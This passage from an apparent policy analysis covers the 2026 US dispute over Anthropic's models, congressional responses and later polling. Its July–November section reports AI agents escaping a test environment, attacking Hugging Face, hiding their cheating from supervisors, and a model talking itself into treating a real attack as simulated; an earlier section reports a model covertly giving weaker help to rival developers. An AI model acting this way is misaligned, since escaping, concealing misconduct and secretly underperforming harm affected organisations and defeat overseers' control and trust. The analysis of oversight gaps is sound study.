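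The order opened what Kingdon calls a policy window. Obernolte and Trahan had a proposal ready, unlike Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein in the Apple case. But the debate in Congress had shifted to whether the executive branch was using its power properly, and auditing a company's safety plan does not settle that question.

### Did the order punish caution?

While the models were still offline, some people concerned about long-term risk argued on internet forums that the order made the world less safe, because other companies may keep quiet about dangers if frank warnings bring a shutdown. Anthropic had warned loudly about Mythos and put unusually strict limits on Fable, which annoyed its customers. The government then restricted Anthropic's models but not its competitors', even though Anthropic said the competitors' models could find the same flaws.

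Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also worried that labs would become less open with the government, Nolan reported. Anthropic instead promised officials more access, but it did so while it needed the government's approval, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how companies that have not yet disclosed anything would act. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how much the labs publish about dangerous abilities in the year before the order and the year after.

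The claim that only Anthropic suffered became weaker within two weeks. On June 26 OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had asked OpenAI to give the model only to vetted partners. An official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first. But OpenAI received a request before a wide release, which is far less disruptive than the order Anthropic received three days after one.

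The second part of the forum argument was about Anthropic's lead. Some people who worry about superintelligence hope that a cautious lab will get well ahead of its rivals and use the time for safety work. Anthropic says it would still pause under such conditions. If it was three months ahead in June, losing its best model for 18 days would have shortened that lead by at most about a fifth, and probably less, because staff could use the older Claude Opus 4.8 and the order did not apply to American citizens. A permanent ban on foreign employees would have been much more serious, but the government lifted the controls.

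The dispute also gave people new reasons to doubt Anthropic's warnings. Thompson asked why the company would "fight with the government doing exactly what you claim to want". The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the order and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Anthropic answered that it wants a law rather than a sudden command, which is consistent with what it said before the order but harder to summarize in a headline than the charge of hypocrisy.

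Critics took one of Anthropic's precautions against the larger risk as further evidence that the company wanted control over everyone else. At launch, Fable secretly gave less effective help to anyone trying to build a frontier model, because Anthropic was concerned about speeding up AI development across the industry. After complaints, Anthropic made the restriction visible to users. Thompson argued that the company had confirmed the Pentagon's fear that it would silently alter its models to get its way. Critics also suspected it of using safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

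The order gave voters a confusing signal about where the parties stood on AI. A Republican administration had imposed the strongest restriction yet on an AI model, and the Democratic senator Brian Schatz complained that the administration no longer believed in a free market. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". He may be right about the use of government power, but the parties did not simply harden their usual positions. A Republican voter who followed the news could have concluded that powerful AI was dangerous, that Anthropic was irresponsible, or both.

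In Washington, at least, the order seems to have damaged confidence in improvised decisions more than support for oversight, despite the objection that it discredited the whole idea of regulating particular models. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called the order "simply cartoonish", and customers saw how easily officials could switch off a product they relied on. Bruce Schneier's point that other models would soon catch up makes such a ban look futile as well as clumsy. But the members of Congress in Politico's article did not say they had turned against reviewing models. Most wanted clearer rules, and Gottheimer thought the case for mandatory review had become stronger. Froman likewise concluded that the existing arrangements were "wholly inadequate".

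The damage may have been greater abroad. French politicians said the shutdown showed how dangerous it was to depend on American AI. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, responded by criticising his own country for putting safety ahead of building AI. Governments that respond by developing their own frontier models will add to the number of developers that any treaty on superintelligence would have to cover, and they may also be less willing to trust the United States to run it. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump had issued a memorandum meant to stop companies from switching off AI systems the American military depends on. Just Security pointed out that the export order did something very similar to allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems.

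### Which policies reached beyond hacking

The table lists the main policies of that summer and how far each covered long-term risk.

| Date | Policy | What it covers | Connection with the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Came first, prompted by Mythos |
| June 4 | Draft Great American AI Act | Catastrophic risk, including from models used only inside a lab | Came first |
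| June 12 | Export order | Access to two models, because of hacking | Started the dispute |
| June 30 | Anthropic's promises to the government | Mostly hacking, with early access to models that advance other abilities relevant to national security | Part of the settlement |
| August | Voluntary testing framework | Unpublished, but based on the order of June 2 | Already due by August 1 |

The executive branch's policies dealt almost entirely with cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the June 2 order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making AI follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems against attack. The Center for AI Safety noted that the order gave much of the testing to security agencies such as the NSA instead of making CAISI the lead. Officials then reportedly told CAISI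 to stop publishing its evaluations. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence passing from Sacks and Sriram Krishnan to a wider group that included Lutnick, who signed the export order.

A test of hacking ability could still catch some models that pose a larger risk. Finding flaws in software takes skill at coding, reasoning and working independently, and so does AI research. The House members made this connection in their May letter. A model capable of automating most AI research would therefore probably be good at hacking and qualify as a covered model.

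Testers who measure hacking would not learn whether the model deceives its makers or resists correction. The 30 days of government access come before a release to outside partners, so a lab could use the model internally for months beforehand, when it would be most useful for building a successor. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that developers can also decline to take part.

It is hard to tell whether officials closed any of these gaps in the testing framework. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10. Keeping the standard for hacking tests secret is partly justified, since publishing the details could help attackers. Secrecy about which risks the framework covers is harder to defend, and it prevents outsiders from judging whether the government considered loss of control.

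The Center for AI Safety drew a more hopeful lesson from the export order. If the government will block a model because of its hacking ability, it could also forbid companies to fully automate AI development. The order shows that officials are willing to act quickly against a leading company, even when it harms the industry somewhat. Export control, however, is poorly suited to enforcing such a ban. It can keep foreigners away from a model, but American employees could still use that model to build the next one. Stopping them would require a different legal power, which neither the June 2 order nor the settlement with Anthropic provided.

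The dispute therefore increased political attention to frontier AI and strengthened demand in Congress for rules, but its direct effects on policy mostly concerned hacking. The main proposal that covered catastrophic risk predated the dispute. Legislators did grow more concerned about loss of control that summer, but not because of the dispute. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), published about two months before the midterms, linked the growing concern to recent incidents in which AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on their own.

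## Escaped models and insiders' warnings, July to November 2026

On July 21, 2026, three weeks after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. Over the next four months, employees of the leading labs warned publicly that their companies might lose control of AI altogether. Earlier disputes had been about contracts, state laws and hacking. Now people were arguing about loss of control, so the period gives some idea of how much attention that risk can attract when it is the subject of the news.

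### Models that left their tests

Labs test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, in closed environments that should have no internet connection. In an August 10 letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, 19 House Democrats described how an OpenAI model escaped from one. They wrote that the model reportedly got out through a previously unknown software flaw and moved around the internet for days without detection (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Its target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that work on their own) took part, looking for answers to the exercise OpenAI had set them. They tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

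Anthropic began checking its own test records on July 23 and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The earliest, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. According to Anthropic's description, which Casar (2026) quoted in a later letter to the company, Mythos 5 reasoned correctly that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

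These incidents were much closer to loss of control than anything in the earlier disputes. The *International AI Safety Report* gives ability, tendency and opportunity as the conditions for loss of control, and OpenAI's test met them in a limited way for a few days. It was not loss of control in the report's strict sense, because OpenAI was able to quarantine the model at the centre of the incident.

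### Congress questions the labs

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent Anthropic a list of questions on August 10, the same day as the letter to Johnson. Anthropic replied on August 24. On September 2 Casar called the reply "insufficient" and published his reasons. Anthropic had not released its logs, and it had not told him how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, or whether it would keep trying to build AI that improves itself before it had safeguards to prevent a recurrence. He gave the company until September 15 to answer in full.

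This was also a public dispute between a lab and part of the government, but it was about the larger risk. Casar had far less power than the Commerce Department, which had taken two models offline within hours. His party was in the minority in the House, so he could not issue a subpoena, and Anthropic could decline to release its logs without immediate penalty. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was in a stronger position. LaCasse reported that Hawley told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a Senate subcommittee would investigate the Hugging Face attack, and asked 16 questions about it.

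Even here the subject narrowed a little. Casar's letters to Anthropic referred to "cybersecurity incidents", and the 19 House members devoted a paragraph of their letter to unemployment. But the members also warned that the escapes might be an early sign of "a much larger catastrophe", and asked Johnson to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify under oath. The Anthropic-funded network Public First Action had spent money to support one of the 19, Valerie Foushee, but this evidently did not stop her from challenging the company.

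The bluntest letter came from Sanders (2026), who wrote on August 10 to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He asked them to pause AI development and reminded each company that it had promised to stop if its models became too dangerous. For Anthropic, he quoted its 2023 commitment to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic had withdrawn the general form of that commitment in February, during its quarrel with the Pentagon, and the senators who spoke to Axios that week did not mention the withdrawal. Sanders did not mention it either, but he called the failure to pause a betrayal, drawing attention to the promise about six months after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

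The incidents led to at least one delay in frontier development. According to Casar, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and on August 26 it published a full technical report. Anthropic agreed to an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. The June order had interrupted access to finished models but had not stopped anyone from training new ones. The labs' own alarm may explain the delay better than pressure from Congress, since OpenAI had a strong reason to check its safeguards whether or not any legislator wrote to it.

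### Warnings from the people building AI

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) says in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the letter followed the OpenAI escape. Sanders quoted the letter's warning of a "real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Anthropic had made a similar case on June 4 in *When AI builds itself*.

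On September 3 Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause advanced AI, with Casar as a cosponsor. The bill, whose full text he had not yet released, would direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In June Andrea Miotti had cited the export order to argue for a similar ban, while Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack. On the day of Sanders's announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president said might qualify as AGI.

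Five days later, on September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. On X he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent.

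More senior figures had given similar warnings before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", his post received 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning got about 1 million views in two days. Axios counted 142 million views of Coxon's post within a day and a half. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so these figures are better for comparing posts than for counting readers.

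Congress reacted within 36 hours. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a compulsory kill switch. Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually emphasises beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Cruz knew only what he had read in the press. By September 10 he was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. LaCasse cites people familiar with the talks who said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill and that the bill might appear within a week. LaCasse thought Congress was unlikely to pass any such bill before the November elections.

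The heads of the companies also supported finding ways to control the speed of AI development. Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the general idea. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, now lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company also wanted global standards, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". These were statements of intent, and companies could support pacing in general while opposing any particular limit. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

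### The backlash

Some people immediately suspected that someone had organised the alarm. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier AI company, wrote that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been prepared for a long time. He was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who believed that Coxon's post was the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), Thayer's evidence was that accounts known for warning about extinction had spread the post in its first minutes, which strongly influence how widely X shows a post. Many of the people behind those accounts depended on the same funding networks, and two of the main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that the post came so soon after Sanders's bill.

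The funding links are real and are a good reason to ask who pays for AI safety advocacy. But people who worry about extinction were likely to share Coxon's post first even if nobody had asked them to. The timing is also weak evidence, because by September there was news about AI risk nearly every week. If the aim was regulation that would protect Anthropic from competitors, as in the older charge of regulatory capture, it was risky to rely on a former employee who accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

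The opponents of AI safety campaigners were organised too. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts from dozens of X accounts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, and they became much more common afterwards. The most active accounts included those of Leading the Future, other groups opposed to regulation, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the White House.

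Johnston sides with the people issuing warnings. He searched for accounts that were promoting the attacks, so his results can show that industry groups took part but not what share of sceptics they represented. One would also expect criticism to rise after a post with well over 100 million views, even without coordination. He acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as hype for AI companies.

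The party cue matters more than the question of coordination. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". David Sacks had dismissed predictions of catastrophe a year earlier, but now the president himself was telling his supporters what to think about the larger risk. In June his administration had restricted a model it considered dangerous, so supporters could reasonably have been confused.

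Newport, another sceptic, argued that the labs do not know how to build superintelligence and that the Hugging Face attack was evidence of negligence. He compared OpenAI's test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that at least one would reach its destination without crashing. He expected further damage from hacking but no catastrophe. He still wanted outsiders to intervene, because he thought the labs' belief in superintelligence made them reckless. His article shows that the same incidents could increase support for controlling AI labs without increasing belief in the larger risk.

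### What the polls recorded

The best repeated measure of public concern is a YouGov poll question that asks Americans how concerned they are about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov first asked it in 2023, when 19 percent of Americans were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. The table shows the sum of those two percentages for each poll.

| Date of poll | People asked | Concerned | Disputes since the previous poll |
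|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | |
| November 27 to December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | The fight over SB 1047 |
| March 5 to 7, 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | |
| June 27 to 30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | |
| March 31 to April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | Sacks and Anthropic; Anthropic and the Pentagon |

A difference between two of the smaller polls is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 5.5 points. The increase that YouGov (2025) reported between March and June 2025 is just above that threshold, and it came before the public dispute between the federal government and Anthropic. Concern was only two points higher in the next poll (YouGov, 2026), taken a month after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute therefore had no detectable effect on this measure in either direction. The low point reported by MarketingProfs,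 a trade publication, came after the fight over SB 1047, but a year had passed since the previous poll and many other things could explain the fall.

The question doesn't separate how likely people think extinction is from how much they worry about it. Someone who thinks it very unlikely may still be "concerned about the possibility" because it would be so terrible, while someone who thinks it likely may try not to worry. Hoes and Gilardi had split their own question about AI's risks for a similar reason. The flaw matters less for comparisons over time, since every poll had it.

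Other pollsters worded their questions differently, so combining their results would produce a false trend. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled in the week before June 4, 2026 said AI was likely to cause human extinction. In mid-September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw such a risk. At the end of the month, 73 percent told Quinnipiac University they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". On one graph, these figures would make fear of extinction appear to have almost tripled since June, but the first question asked whether extinction was likely, and the last asked whether people worried about a potential threat. Quinnipiac also polls by telephone, whereas YouGov's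 spring 2026 poll was online, and 18 percent of its respondents chose "not sure".

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. A second release with the same title reported 53 percent in September. The escapes, the warnings and Coxon's resignation all came between the two polls, and none of them seems to have changed people's expectations for their own lives. People may think about a threat to humanity separately from AI's effect on their daily routine. The March release reported no question about human survival, so the 73 percent can't be compared with an earlier Quinnipiac figure.

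In September, 52 percent of people polled by Quinnipiac were still more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. But 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, so Sanders's pause was well outside majority opinion.

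Salience probably did change in September. Just before the export order, only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among the 27 percent who thought extinction likely, the share was roughly 7 percent, hardly more than among voters in general. After Coxon resigned, Johnston writes, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had gained more salience in a week than in the previous year. Concern had been widespread for three years without making AI a priority for voters, so a sudden gain in salience was a bigger change than a few more points of concern would have been.

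A limited search found no continuous count of internet searches or news articles about "superintelligence" for 2025 and 2026, or any count of how often members of Congress used the word. Google's search data and the *Congressional Record* would make both counts possible. Without them, the evidence that attention rose in Congress is letters, bills and public statements, which reporters are much more likely to collect when the subject is already in the news.

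### A gap between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was 44 percent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap between the two groups had grown from 3 points to 17.

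This differs from climate change, on which Republicans became more sceptical. Conservatives were about as worried about AI as they had been three years earlier, and the gap opened entirely because liberals became more worried. This comparison is by ideology, not party, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar division between parties on a broader question. In a poll from September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

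The party gap predates the September backlash, although the backlash may have widened it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were already very concerned about AI in general. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* had found 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited about it. The two pollsters asked different questions, so this is only weak evidence that the parties diverged between mid-2025 and spring 2026. That period included the quarrel over state laws and the Pentagon dispute, but also growing opposition to data centres, which was stronger among Democrats.

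### Why the cause is hard to assign

If a pollster had found a ten-point rise in fear of extinction between June and late September, the rise would have reflected the combined effect of several events. By late September, the government had restricted two models and then released them, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the escapes, and more than 1,100 employees had asked for ways to slow down. According to Sanders, AI had also been used to create new viruses for the first time. In six days at the start of September, OpenAI released a more capable model, Sanders proposed his ban and Coxon resigned.

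The events also influenced one another. The employees' letter followed the OpenAI escape, and Sanders cited both when he asked for a pause. Coxon's warning reached people who had been reading about escaped models for seven weeks. If the escapes made people pay attention to Coxon's post, and the post reminded them of the escapes, no calculation can neatly separate their effects.

Coxon and Sharma were both safety-minded employees who left Anthropic in 2026 with a public warning, but Coxon's post, seven months after Sharma's, reached an audience more than a hundred times larger. Either something that changed in those months or something about the posts themselves made the difference. Leike's post in May 2024 also reached a small audience compared with Coxon's, although no dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic was under way. That weakens the case that the dispute crowded out Sharma's warning,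 even though he resigned in the month of the Pentagon's ultimatum.

Lichtenberg offers two other explanations. One is the backlash against data centres. Three organisations that track public opinion found that it turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. The other is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible to people because they keep hearing it. A cascade can begin with an accident, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour, and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If that is what happened, it may be partly a mistake to look for the cause of Coxon's success in earlier events, because the same post might have drawn little attention on another day.

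### Did the June dispute prepare the ground?

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence about the public. It surveyed about 1,300 adults between February 17 and March 20, and again between June 16 and July 19, with 1,241 people answering both times. The second round began four days after the export order and ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the answers could reflect the June dispute but not news of the incidents. About half of the second-round interviews took place while Fable 5 was offline.

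| Answer | February to March | June to July |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country | 42% | 39% |
| Opposes new data centres in the area | 49% | 61% |

Of the three changes in opinion that the researchers tested, only the one on data centres was statistically significant, which also shows that the survey could detect a real shift. The June dispute seems to have left the general public no better informed about AI and not clearly more eager to regulate it. However, the first round of the survey coincided with the Pentagon dispute, so people may already have been hearing more about AI than usual. The survey also did not cover extinction or loss of control, and the dispute could have affected those views without changing the others. Still, these results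 fit Lichtenberg's explanation better than the idea that the June order prepared the public for Coxon.

The order is more likely to have influenced Congress, where members of both parties asked for clearer rules within a week. But some members were already worried about more than hacking before the order. At a House roundtable on April 16, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Republican Eli Crane asked the invited experts whether people might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes members raising many other subjects, from deepfakes to energy use. Still, Crane's question shows that a model's abilities could prompt such concerns without a dispute.

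Members' later letters also suggest that the incidents prompted their concern. Casar, the other House signatories and Sanders did not mention the export order in their August and September letters. It is easier to find evidence that the incidents influenced the dispute over the order, since the five senators who wrote on August 3 to complain about the order cited the July escape as a reason to worry about misaligned AI. But officials do not always know or name what influenced them. The order may have led committees to assign staff to frontier AI, who would then have been available when OpenAI made its disclosure.

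Researchers could look for that effect in drafts and staff memos written between June 12 and July 20, which would show whether anyone in Congress had begun work on loss of control because of the order. The final text of the bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune could show whether the senators borrowed from proposals made during the dispute or from older ones, such as the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on June 4. Researchers could also compare members who spoke publicly about the order with members who did not. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second called for rules on loss of control in September, the order might have prepared the first group to do so. The comparison would have to allow for members' earlier interest, because Obernolte and others who objected to the order were already following frontier AI.

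In September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its voluntary testing framework. That framework grew out of the executive order prompted by Mythos, not the export controls. The April announcement of Mythos, a more capable model, is therefore more likely than the June dispute to have prepared Washington for the autumn, although the dispute may have kept attention on the subject in the weeks between.
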